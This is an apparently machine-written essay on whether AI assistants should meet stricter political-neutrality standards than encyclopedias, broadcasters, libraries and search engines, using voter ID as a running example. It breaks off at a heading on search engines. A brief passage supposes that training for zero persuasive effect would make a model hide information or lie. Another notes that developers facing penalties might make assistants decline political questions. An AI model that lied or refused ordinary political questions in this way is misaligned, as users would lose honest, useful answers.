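# Should AI assistants be held to higher neutrality standards than search engines and reference works?

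## What neutrality means and which tools are being compared

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat and writing products that run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask them about abortion, immigration and taxes, as they have long asked encyclopedias, librarians and search engines, and also use them to draft letters and speeches on those subjects. The older sources all have rules or habits for handling disputed questions, but these differ a good deal. Anyone setting a rule for assistants, whether in a legislature, a procurement office or the company that makes the product, has to decide whether the same question should come under different rules in an encyclopedia article, at a library desk, on a page of search results and in a chat.

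### An example: photo ID at the polls

"Should voters have to show photo ID?" is a useful test case because Americans still dispute it and only part of it is about facts. The US Senate voted down a national photo-ID requirement on 8 August 2026 (Sherman, *Senate rejects bill requiring photo ID to vote*, 2026). In November, North Carolina's voters approved a photo-ID amendment to their state constitution, while about 60 percent of California's voted against a voter-ID measure (Henderson, *Voter ID Results*, 2026). Later that month, Republican congressman Bryan Steil put forward a new federal bill (cdixon, *Voter ID Rules Could Change Under New Republican Bill*, Newsweek, 2026).

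MIT Election Lab's *Voter identification*, an explainer on the research, sets out the dispute over voter ID rules. Supporters argue that strict rules deter fraud and give people confidence in elections. Opponents reply that such fraud is extremely rare, so the rules mainly create barriers, which poorer citizens face most often. The question is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about it because of values, unsettled evidence, or both. Values and evidence need to be considered separately, because a neutrality rule that suits one can suit the other badly.

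Studies disagree about whether strict voter ID laws reduce turnout. *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* used 1.6 billion observations of American voters from 2008 to 2018 to compare changes in states that adopted strict laws with changes in states that did not. It found no negative effect on registration or turnout, overall or for any group by race, gender, age or party. *Strict Voter Identification Laws, Turnout, and Election Outcomes* looked at Florida and Michigan, which let people vote without ID and track those ballots. Across more than 2,000 races, ballots cast without ID made up at most 0.10 percent of votes in Florida and 0.31 percent in Michigan, though this count leaves out anyone who stayed home because they lacked ID. By contrast, Clark's *Skewing the Vote* describes research on four states that had recently passed strict photo-ID laws, where turnout between 2012 and 2016 suffered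 more in racially diverse areas. MIT Election Lab treats the effect on minority turnout as an open question.

The evidence on fraud is much less divided. The Conversation's *Voter ID laws don't seem to suppress minority votes* calls in-person voting fraud "almost nonexistent", even though its own findings on turnout favour the laws' defenders. According to MIT Election Lab, research has not found that strict ID laws consistently raise voters' confidence.

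Even if a study showed that voter ID laws affect turnout by an exact and very small amount, people would still disagree about them. Some would hold that stopping a crime hardly anyone commits doesn't justify turning away any eligible citizen. Others would hold that asking for ID is fair, and that an election should visibly guard against cheating whether or not anybody cheats. Giving these two positions equal space is reasonable because no study can decide between them. But it would be false balance to do the same for the claims that in-person fraud is common and that it is rare. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence is lopsided.

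Even dividing positions on voter ID into "for" and "against" simplifies the debate. Joe Morelle, the leading Democrat on the relevant House committee, told Newsweek that Democrats support voter identification but object to this bill's narrow list of documents, which leaves out student IDs. States also differ in how they treat voters who arrive without ID. Some accept a signed affidavit, while others require a further step after election day before the vote counts.

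### How each tool arrives at an answer

Editors write an encyclopedia article, revise it over time, and give every reader the same text. Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, editors give views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Ballotpedia's *Arguments for and against voter identification laws* instead lists claims and names an advocate for each. Under the claim that ID rules are popular, for example, it includes a 2026 newspaper column by Jonah Goldberg.

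A reference librarian mostly directs readers to sources. If a reader asks about photo ID laws, the librarian finds out what they want to know and points them to books, databases or the text of a bill. A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote. Its operator influences which pages readers see first and which they are unlikely to see at all, but readers still see titles from several publishers and choose among them.

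An AI assistant writes new text for each user, and a second user who words the question differently gets a different text. It will also write a user's own opinion piece on photo ID, which search engines aren't meant to do. Wikipedia's editors must decide which positions are too marginal to include. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that assistants face the same problem for any question a user types, which makes the decision harder.

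The products overlap more than these descriptions suggest. Search companies now put composed summaries on their results pages. Research cited in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that people click through to the linked pages less often when they see a summary. When setting a rule, it makes sense to treat the summary as an assistant's output and the links beneath it as search, whatever the company calls the page.

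### Where slant gets into an assistant

Slant is a systematic tendency in output to favour one side of a contested question. An encyclopedia article has editors and a revision history that can help readers trace its slant. An assistant's slant is harder to trace because it can come from several sources at once, and their effects look alike from the outside.

The first is the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the data behind three open model families and used other language models to label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Nearly all were neutral; in the largest dataset, 3.84 percent leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. They also compared the stances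 in the data on eight policy issues with those the models expressed, and found a correlation of 0.88. Eight issues are not many, and a correlation does not prove that the text caused the stances, though the pattern appeared in most models before any later training.

That later training is the second entry point. Developers turn a raw "base" model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings that people or other models give to its answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven small open models. They described a clash between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant leaning for or against China, while the chat version favoured China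 at odds of roughly 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, the shift went in the direction the developer's home country would suggest, but most shifts were far smaller than Qwen's, and chance alone could produce six out of seven. The base models may also have had leanings that the forced choice did not reveal.

Those two findings partly conflict, but one concerns domestic policy and the other concerns countries, and different biases may well have different origins. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that reading from outside politics. The researchers asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, first directly and then through everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. In the one model family they followed through every stage of training, most of the preferences that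 survived rewording were already in the base model. Preferences that depended on a particular wording became more common at each later stage, rising from 8 percent of the prompts to about 39 percent. If political slant behaves the same way, a rule that only required developers to clean up their training text would miss a good part of the problem.

Developers sometimes change a model's answers on purpose. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the answer and promised a fix. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", as Brookings recounts.

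A developer can also change an assistant in minutes, without retraining it, by adding a passage to its system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. To build test material for an auditing method, *Don't Change My View* (2025) took neutral system prompts and added to each a passage that pushed the model towards an ideology.

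Many assistants look up web pages and write from them, but the political slant of those sources is a poor guide to the slant of the answer. Brookings gave political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning, yet its answers leaned liberal.

Slant can also vary with the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers by the user's inferred politics. When asked whether America needs voter registration, ChatGPT briefly mentioned problems with the current system in its answers for the Democratic and neutral profiles, but acknowledged none in its answer for the Republican profile. An encyclopedia article cannot vary this way because everybody reads the same one.

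### Four things that neutrality can mean

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a test of political even-handedness in 2025 and conceded that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", a remark reported in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. That is a reasonable start, but a tool can favour a viewpoint in more than one way.

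Neutrality of aim means that nobody responsible for the tool set out to help one side. Neutrality of procedure means that the tool's methods treat both sides alike, for instance by holding a study that helps the case for photo ID to the same standard as one that hurts it. Neutrality of content means that the selection of facts and choice of words favour neither side. Neutrality of effect means that the tool moves readers no further towards one side than the other. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished aim, procedure and effect, and held that no institution could satisfy all three together; he thought neutrality of effect was impossible (Dai and Xiao 2025, *Embracing Contradiction*). This section adds content to his list because it is the part that readers and testers can see.

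The photo-ID question shows that the same text can move public opinion in either direction, depending on what people believed beforehand. If an assistant summarised the research accurately, a user who believed that ID laws keep millions from the polls would become less worried about them, while a user who believed that impostors swing elections would become less convinced that the laws are needed. The assistant would on balance increase public support for photo ID if the first kind of user were more common, and reduce it if the second kind were.

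*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes how a developer could instead train for zero effect, by measuring the shift in users' voting intentions and adjusting the model until the shift disappears. Such a model would hide crucial information, argue against a user who was changing their mind, or lie, because the training penalizes every change of mind, even a well-founded one. This seems to me reason enough to keep effect out of the definition, though a large shift in one direction is still a good reason to examine the content.

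Intending to be neutral does not guarantee even content either. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) notes that many AI companies publicly say their models are neutral or that they are trying to make them so. Yet when Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues, the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all won more approval from the liberal side. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Under Stray's own criterion, maximum equal approval, an answer should win as much approval as possible from each side, and equally from both.) Intentions are also hard to establish from outside, which makes them awkward to write into a rule.

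An assistant that always gives each side one paragraph follows an even procedure, but it will still mislead if one of the paragraphs presents in-person fraud as common. A single phrase can also slant an answer. The advocacy group VoteRiders (2026) reported that Californians had rejected a proposal that "would have made voting harder for eligible citizens", and Steil calls his bill "commonsense". An assistant that used either phrase in its own voice would be taking a side before the user had heard the arguments.

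Fisher and colleagues argue that refusing to answer does not achieve neutrality, because taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that complete neutrality is impossible, but they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. A standard can be based on degrees of neutrality, as long as it specifies which of the four senses applies.

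### Four things that "higher" can mean

A call to hold assistants to a higher standard than search engines or reference works is ambiguous too. It can ask for any of these:

1. Less slant tolerated. A gap in approval that people would put up with in a reference article would count as a failure in an assistant. To apply this fairly, somebody has to measure both tools on one scale, which is awkward when one produces an essay and the other a list of links.
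2. More tasks covered. An encyclopedia's rule governs its articles. A rule for assistants could also take in summaries, edits to a user's draft, and requested advocacy, meaning one-sided text that the user has asked for.
3. More proof demanded. The permitted slant stays the same, but the developer has to publish tests that outsiders can repeat. Brookings complains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations are too opaque for anyone to tell how the companies built them or whether a developer could game them.
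4. Stronger enforcement. Breaking the rule costs more: a lost government contract or a fine, say, where an encyclopedia's editors would merely rewrite the paragraph.

A neutrality rule that covers more tasks needs different standards for different requests. A one-sided case for photo ID is a fault in reply to an open question about the policy, but it is right for a campaigner who wants a speech. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) treats neutrality as a property of the prompt and the response together, so its experts first classify the request and then apply a standard for that type. For a speech, the sensible standard is that a campaigner on the other side should get an equally good one.

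Each of the four demands can also change without the others. A legislature might allow an assistant as much slant as an encyclopedia and still require far more proof of compliance, because nobody can look up an assistant's revision history. The effects of enforcement depend heavily on which sense of neutrality is being enforced. Fines for unequal effect would punish a developer whose assistant reported the turnout studies correctly. To fine a developer for partisan aims, a regulator would need evidence of what the developer intended.

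## How encyclopedias and newsrooms balance disputed questions

An encyclopedia editor, a television producer and a newspaper columnist might all cover the photo-ID question, but only the columnist could tell people how to vote on it. The other two work under rules that limit what their institutions may assert in their own voice. People have argued over those rules for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

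### Wikipedia's rule as a procedure

Volunteers write Wikipedia under a neutral point of view policy ("NPOV" for short), which the editors of an individual article cannot vote to set aside. The goal is neutral content, but most of the policy is procedure. Someone writing an article on voter ID laws would proceed roughly like this:

1. Collect reliable sources, meaning published work with a reputation for fact-checking. Bias alone doesn't rule a source out, so an advocacy group's count of voters without ID can go in if the group gets its facts right.
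2. Give each view its due weight, going by its prominence in those sources and not by its popularity among editors or the public. Weight covers placement, detail and pictures as well as length. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, offered a rule of thumb in 2003: if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent adherents, and if hardly anyone holds it, it belongs at most in a side article. Both main positions on photo ID pass that test easily. A theory that busloads of impostors decide presidential elections does not.
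3. Attribute opinions to whoever holds them. The article can't call ID laws racist. It can report that in 2016 a federal appeals court found that North Carolina's legislature had targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision".
4. State uncontested facts plainly. Writing "some researchers believe that in-person fraud is rare" would make a settled point look disputed.
5. Keep an impartial tone. "Voter suppression law" and "election integrity law" are both out as descriptions, and "said" is safer than "claimed". Editors should also fold the arguments into the account where they can, because separate "for" and "against" sections tend to turn an article into a debate.
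6. Settle disagreements on the talk page, a public discussion page attached to every article. The edit history, which is also public, shows who changed what.

The research on voter ID laws and turnout shows how much judgement this leaves to editors. A 2017 paper in the *Journal of Politics* found that strict ID laws cut turnout among racial minorities. Justin Grimmer and four other political scientists reanalysed the data and reported that, after they corrected errors, the estimated effect could be positive, negative or zero. The original researchers stood by their result. The policy points towards reporting the 2017 paper alongside the criticism and giving more room to the larger body of work. Giving each side one sentence would mislead readers, since most studies have found little or no effect on turnout, while leaving the paper out would hide a finding that people still cite.

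Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, objects that the rule against false balance lets editors pick winners "regardless of how views are found in the general population", which he calls the reverse of neutral. His objection is weak when the question is whether in-person voter fraud is common, because public opinion is not evidence of how often people impersonate voters. It is much stronger when the question is whether requiring ID is fair. Polls show broad public support for ID requirements, and political scientists and journalists have no special authority on how much inconvenience a voter should put up with. Yet under the due weight rule, editors judge a view's prominence by what such people publish. Anyone borrowing the rule for assistants would do well to apply it to factual claims and find another way to divide space between values.

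Editors also disagree about what neutrality requires. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, most disputes arise because one editor assumes that a factual sentence must also be neutral. An article on photo ID laws for voters could open with the rarity of fraud, then discuss voters who lack documents, and not give supporters' reasons until the ninth paragraph. Every sentence might be true, and the article would still be slanted. Nobody at Wikipedia has the job of ruling on which version is neutral. The arbitration committee deals with editors' conduct and leaves content to discussion, so the outcome depends on which editors take part and how long they persist.

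### Britannica's experts against Wikipedia's crowd

*Encyclopædia Britannica* relies more on choosing the right experts. Its editors get material from them, consult them to settle disputes, and cut each article to a set length. Most of the editing happens before publication. For an article on voter ID, a political scientist would probably write a draft, an editor would query it, and readers would see only the finished version.

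Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of articles about US politics from the two encyclopedias, all collected on the same day in June 2012. They measured slant using 1,000 phrases that one party's politicians favour over the other's, such as "death tax", the Republican name for the estate tax. An article's slant score is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican, with extremes of about 0.6 in either direction. Its bias score is the slant score's distance from zero.

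Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned slightly Democratic, Wikipedia more so, with average slants of −0.06 and −0.02 respectively. Wikipedia's average bias was 0.14, twice Britannica's 0.07. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica did on civil rights and government, and further towards the Republicans on immigration.

Much of the difference in bias between Wikipedia and Britannica comes from article length. Wikipedia's articles averaged about 4,100 words and Britannica's about 1,800, and a longer article has more chances to include a phrase from the list. When Greenstein and Zhu controlled for length, the gap in bias shrank by about two thirds. Per word, Wikipedia was less biased. Both total bias and bias per word are valid measures, because some readers finish an article and get all of its slant, while others skim the opening and get only part of it. Anyone who tests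 assistants faces the same choice of measure, since their answers can run from one line to several pages.

Revision seems to reduce bias, but slowly. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The average article in the sample had been revised more than 1,900 times, which Greenstein and Zhu concluded was still too few to remove the bias. On the most heavily revised articles, the two encyclopedias scored about the same. Those articles may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that revision made them more neutral.

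Phrase counting is also a crude measure for Wikipedia because it cannot separate what an encyclopedia asserts from what it reports other people as saying. An article that quotes a Republican senator on the "death tax" and attributes the words properly follows Wikipedia's policy, but its score still moves towards the Republicans. However, Greenstein and Zhu got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only the 638 phrases that have a real alternative, such as "estate tax". The articles they analysed are now fourteen years old.

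### An encyclopedia written by a model

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles come entirely from its model Grok. The company presented it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has called "Wokepedia". The two encyclopedias allow a rare comparison of human and machine writing on the same subjects.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, took 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023 and had an article in both encyclopedias. They placed each politician on nine ideological dimensions, including economics, immigration, LGBT equality and populism, using scores that experts had given to the politician's party. Then they had four models read each article and rate it on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.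 All four rated Wikipedia's articles as neutral more often than Grokipedia's, though the size of the gap varied a good deal:

| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

When the judges found bias, it was more often in the politician's favour. Some ministers have good records, so a favourable article isn't necessarily slanted, and the ideological pattern is more informative than the totals. Grokipedia's ratings became more favourable the further right a politician's party stood on economics, while Wikipedia's did not change with economics. Support for LGBT equality was associated with more favourable ratings in Wikipedia and less favourable ones in Grokipedia. Because both encyclopedias cover the same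 people, the politicians' records can't explain why the pattern differs between them.

The effects are modest. Grokipedia ratings rose by 0.22 when a party was one standard deviation further right on economics, on a scale where neighbouring labels are one point apart. Vlahos and colleagues found that their statistical model explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and only 6 percent in Wikipedia's, and took this as a sign that ideology matters more in Grokipedia. But the model also accounts for some judges being stricter than others, so ideology explains less of the variation than those figures suggest.

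The audit's weakest part is its use of models as judges. All four chose the same label for only 24 percent of the articles. Their ratings were within one point of each other 88 percent of the time, but that is not hard when three of the four rated most articles neutral. Claude rated three quarters of its articles as biased and DeepSeek about an eighth, so a regulator who relied on one model could get very different failure rates depending on which one they chose. The researchers did not compare the ratings with those of human readers.

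The judges may also share a preference for Wikipedia's style. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 percent of the labels stayed the same, which suggests that the wording of the instructions made little difference. But the models may still have learned their idea of neutrality from Wikipedia, whose text developers commonly use for training. Because the four models learned from much the same material, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. Grok's ratings are the hardest to dismiss because they scored its own encyclopedia as less neutral, though only by about four percentage points.

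The audit covers politicians' biographies, so it can't show how either encyclopedia handles voter ID. It does give reason to doubt that replacing human editors with a model removes slant. Grokipedia's stated aim was greater neutrality, but its content appears to tilt at least as much as Wikipedia's, in a different direction.

### Due impartiality in British broadcasting

Wikipedia's editors chose their own neutrality policy, whereas British law requires broadcasters to be impartial, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces this. Its code requires "due impartiality" in news and on matters of political controversy or current public policy. "Due" means appropriate to the topic and the kind of programme, so broadcasters do not have to divide time equally or air every argument.

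Ofcom's strictest rule bars the company that provides a channel from expressing any view of its own on these matters. Presenters may give their opinions outside the news, provided that the programme or a linked series adequately represents other views. A "personal view" programme can be openly partisan if the audience knows this from the start. On major controversies, national broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in each programme or across clearly linked ones. Most local radio stations have the looser duty of not giving one set of views undue prominence across their programmes as a whole.

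Britain began requiring photo ID at polling stations in 2023. Under Ofcom's code, a national channel could not broadcast an editorial calling for the requirement to be repealed, but one of its talk-show hosts could argue for repeal with an opponent in the studio. A local station's host could argue for repeal without an opponent present, as long as the station's other programmes aired the opposing case.

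These practices offer little guidance on text that someone requests and then presents as their own. When an assistant drafts a campaigner's speech against photo ID, the nearest equivalent is the personal-view programme, where partisanship is acceptable because everyone knows whose view it is. The comparison fails if the assistant adds opinions the campaigner never held.

Broadcasters test the limits of "due" impartiality. In 2023 two Conservative MPs who presented a programme on GB News, a right-leaning channel, interviewed the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt. According to the law firm Wiggin, the channel argued that the programme was "neither pro nor anti Conservative". It cited one presenter's remark that a Labour government under Jeremy Corbyn might have approved of Hunt's policies, and said the opinions on air had shown how divided the Conservatives were. Ofcom still found a breach,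 because the programme had given little room to views from outside the party. It later fined the channel £100,000 over another programme, in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. GB News challenged the decision, and in December 2026 the High Court sided with Ofcom, according to The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026).

Some critics think Ofcom is still too lenient. When an MP put this to its new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, in October 2026, Cheshire suggested that two of the critics set up "a left-wing version of GB News". Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, called the reply remarkable and argued that the regulator misunderstands the law. The code supports Barnett on this point. It puts the duty on each broadcaster separately, so a second partisan channel would not remedy the first one's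 breach. Similarly, a conservative AI assistant and a progressive one might balance each other across the market, but that would do little for a person who uses only one of them.

The BBC's *Guidance* on impartiality, updated in June 2025, describes the corporation's own guidelines as more demanding than Ofcom's code. The BBC also limits its neutrality, saying that its impartiality "incorporates the principles of a democratic society". An earlier edition of the guidelines likewise told staff that due impartiality did not require "absolute neutrality on every issue". A BBC presenter therefore has to be impartial about whether voters should have to show photo ID, but not about whether citizens should have the vote at all.

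These statutory standards applied mainly to BBC broadcasts until December 2025, when the government extended them to the BBC's online material. The following July, Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) set out draft rules for written articles, apps and social media accounts, including reposts. The draft again bars the BBC from expressing its own opinion on political controversies. It also tells the BBC to take account of how personalised and interactive the online experience is, without specifying what difference that should make. Under these rules, a BBC web article on photo ID would have to meet a legal impartiality test that does not apply to a newspaper article on the same subject.

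### Why newspapers may take sides

British newspapers endorse parties and campaign for changes in the law. The Editors' Code, which most have signed up to, allows this if they distinguish comment from fact. Many American papers keep their newsroom separate from their opinion pages, but only by custom. The usual justification for letting papers take sides is that anyone can publish one without a government licence and readers can buy a different one, so balance can come from the range of papers on sale.

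The United States once had a balance rule for broadcasters too. Under the Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949, stations had to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance, so they could not achieve balance by staying silent. They also had to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Unlike a British station, an American one could broadcast its own opinion, but it then had to make room for other people's.

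The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A small Pennsylvania station had aired an attack by a preacher, Billy James Hargis, on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book criticising the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Court reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government had to choose who got a licence and could require those it chose to share their airtime. It also held that the rights of listeners came before those of the station.

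Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. A Florida law entitled candidates to free space to answer a newspaper's attacks. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it after the *Miami Herald* ran editorials against him. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court unanimously struck the law down, holding that the choice of what to print belongs to editors. Tornillo's side had argued that newspapers were also scarce, because few owners controlled them and hardly anybody could afford to start one. The Court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the *Herald*, without mentioning *Red Lion*. Concentrated ownership was evidently not enough to justify a duty of balance, which is relevant to assistants because a handful of companies make the leading ones.

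The two rulings also differed on whether outlets would avoid a subject if airing one view obliged them to give space to another. In *Red Lion* the Court called this danger speculative, but in *Tornillo* it thought editors might well conclude that the safe course was to avoid controversy. By 1987 the FCC had adopted the second view for broadcasting. It found that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, even though the doctrine's first duty was meant to prevent this. It also found that the growth in the number of outlets had weakened the scarcity argument, and it stopped enforcing the rule. Developers facing penalties for slanted answers would have a similar incentive to make their assistants decline political questions.

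Some narrower rules survive, such as equal opportunities for candidates to use a station's airtime, but American broadcasters are now otherwise free to be as one-sided as newspapers. An official who objects to slant in a news product has to look for another legal basis, as the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, did in its letter to Apple about Apple News.

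## How librarians and search engines treat competing viewpoints

Librarians and search engines mostly send people to text that somebody else wrote, while encyclopedia editors and broadcasters are responsible for the text they put out. The norms for librarians and search engines therefore deal with which sources a person can reach and how easily, and don't require anyone to write a balanced answer.

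### What librarians owe to competing views

Many American public libraries have adopted the American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights*, under which they should provide material "presenting all points of view on current and historical issues" and not remove any because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". In the association's separate code of ethics, librarians promise "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests" and undertake not to let their personal beliefs interfere with access to the library's collection.

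No library can stock every point of view, and the American Library Association doesn't expect one to. Its *Politics in American Libraries*, last amended in June 2025, calls for a variety of perspectives on each issue, within the library's budget and the community's needs, but not for equal numbers of books. The Reference and User Services Association is its division for staff who answer the public's questions. That division's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians* also requires librarians to weigh accuracy and authority when they choose reference works. They are supposed to keep their own convictions out of the choice.

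Variety and accuracy sometimes conflict. A library could easily stock one book arguing that photo-ID laws protect elections and another arguing that they keep poor people from voting. A self-published book claiming that busloads of impostors decide presidential elections is a harder case, because it presents a point of view on a current issue but a librarian who checks for accuracy would turn it down. Wikipedia's due weight rule would keep the theory out of the main article. The library rules have no equivalent, so the decision depends on the librarian's judgement and the library's own written policy.

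Once a book is on the shelf, readers are supposed to judge it for themselves. The American Library Association's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights* opposes labels that would prejudice readers against a book and adds that offering a book doesn't mean the library agrees with it.

### A reference interview about voter ID

When someone asks a librarian for "something on voter ID", the conversation that follows is called a reference interview. The Reference and User Services Association revised its guidelines for these interviews in 2023, and a library blog reproduces them, with a Chinese translation, as *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024).

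The librarian begins by asking what the visitor hopes to find out, because people's questions usually change during the conversation. The visitor might want to know which documents to bring on election day, or might be writing a school essay or a letter to a state senator. The librarian restates the request to check it and avoids expressing judgement, especially on a controversial topic. That includes facial expressions, such as raising an eyebrow at the letter to the senator.

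Say the visitor is writing an essay on whether photo-ID laws reduce turnout. The librarian asks what they have already tried, then searches with them, sharing the screen and explaining the choice of sources and search terms. The choice of terms matters here because "voter suppression" and "election integrity" will bring up different authors. The librarian then helps the visitor assess the results for accuracy, authority and bias, points out if a report comes from an advocacy group, and can show them how to check one source against others. At the end, the librarian makes sure the visitor has what they need and refers them elsewhere if the library can't help. For example, someone who only wanted to know which ID to bring would do best to ask the county election office.

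This procedure doesn't require the librarian to supply both sides. A visitor who asks for the best case for photo ID should get it, and the librarian may also offer the opposing case. The word "unbiased" in the code of ethics comes closest to a duty of balance, but it most naturally means treating requests alike. If one visitor asked for the case for photo ID and left with three peer-reviewed studies, while another asked for the case against and left with a pamphlet, the librarian would have fallen short, even if each conversation looked fair by itself. Sending mirror-image requests to an AI assistant tests for the same fault.

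Librarians can keep their opinions out of an exchange more easily than AI assistants can, because they contribute fewer of the words. When a librarian hands over a study, the reader knows that someone else wrote it. An assistant that explains the research on turnout has to decide how to describe it.

### Librarians disagree about neutrality

American librarians have argued over neutrality since at least the early 1970s, when the library educator David Berninghausen complained that social campaigns were displacing the profession's commitment to intellectual freedom. At the American Library Association's 2018 midwinter meeting, James LaRue, who then ran its Office for Intellectual Freedom, defended neutrality as a promise to serve everyone and give all views a place. Chris Bourg, the director of libraries at MIT, replied that libraries had never been neutral, because choosing what to collect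 and whom to serve expresses values.

A few months later the dispute spread to the association's policy on meeting rooms. In June 2018 its council adopted wording that named hate groups among those a library couldn't turn away if it let other groups use its rooms. Many librarians objected, and the council rescinded the wording in August.

The American Library Association's *ALA adopts new Code of Ethics principle on racial and social justice* (2021) reports that the council voted unanimously to add a ninth principle to the code, which commits librarians to "advance racial and social justice", among other things. Becky Calzada is blunter in her prologue to the association's *Intellectual Freedom Manual* (2026): "Libraries are not neutral spaces—they are purposeful ones."

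Part of this disagreement is about what neutrality means. Calzada thinks libraries should not be neutral in their aims, because they exist to promote free inquiry. But she defends a neutral procedure, in which anyone can look into any idea without a gatekeeper, and LaRue would presumably agree with that.

The ninth principle is harder to reconcile with the rest of the code. Many opponents of photo-ID laws regard them as a racial injustice, so a librarian following the ninth principle might put up a display about voter suppression. A colleague following the rule on personal beliefs might leave the display out or add the supporters' case. The code doesn't settle which of them is right, since its preamble states that the principles "cannot and do not dictate conduct to cover particular situations", and the association has no power to discipline either of them. Anyone who wants assistants to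 be "neutral like a librarian" would therefore have to specify which principle they mean.

### Llano County and the power to remove books

Elected officials can also override librarians. In 2022 seven library users sued Llano County, Texas, over the removal of 17 books from its library. Seven were for small children, such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. Others dealt with sex education, gender dysphoria or American racism, among them Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*. The county said the library had removed the books by routine criteria, such as being outdated or seldom borrowed. The trial judge found that the main motive was to keep readers away from particular views, and ordered the library to put the books back.

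The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reheard *Little v. Llano County* (2025) with 17 judges. Ten of them held that the right to receive information doesn't allow anyone to challenge a library's choice of which books to buy, keep or remove. They reasoned that a reader who can't find a book there can buy it or borrow it from a friend. Seven of the ten also held that a library's selection is the government's own speech. In their view, a library that shelves books is telling the public, "We think these books are worth reading."

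The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books with "Descriptions or Visual Depictions"* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, attributes the government-speech theory to all ten judges. But the opinion's tally shows that three of them declined to join that part, which left it short of a majority. This matters because the theory is the more sweeping of the two. The seven who joined it did agree with the librarians' association that a library doesn't adopt the message of every book it lends.

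The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. The refusal set no national precedent but left the ruling in force in the three states, where the American Library Association predicted in *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) that it would "significantly restrict the freedom to read".

Other courts have since considered the question for school libraries. In April 2026, an Eighth Circuit panel sided with Iowa over a law that bars books describing sex acts from school libraries, according to the Volokh Conspiracy post. The panel cited *Llano* but relied mainly on an older Supreme Court decision that lets schools control their curriculum on reasonable educational grounds. The same month, Eleventh Circuit judges asked Florida's lawyers how far the government-speech argument went. The lawyers answered that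 even a school library with only Republican authors would be legal, Bloomberg Law reported in *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026).

At least in the Fifth Circuit's three states, then, the promise to offer "all points of view" is a matter of professional ethics, and readers can't use the First Amendment to make a county keep that promise.

### How search engines rank pages

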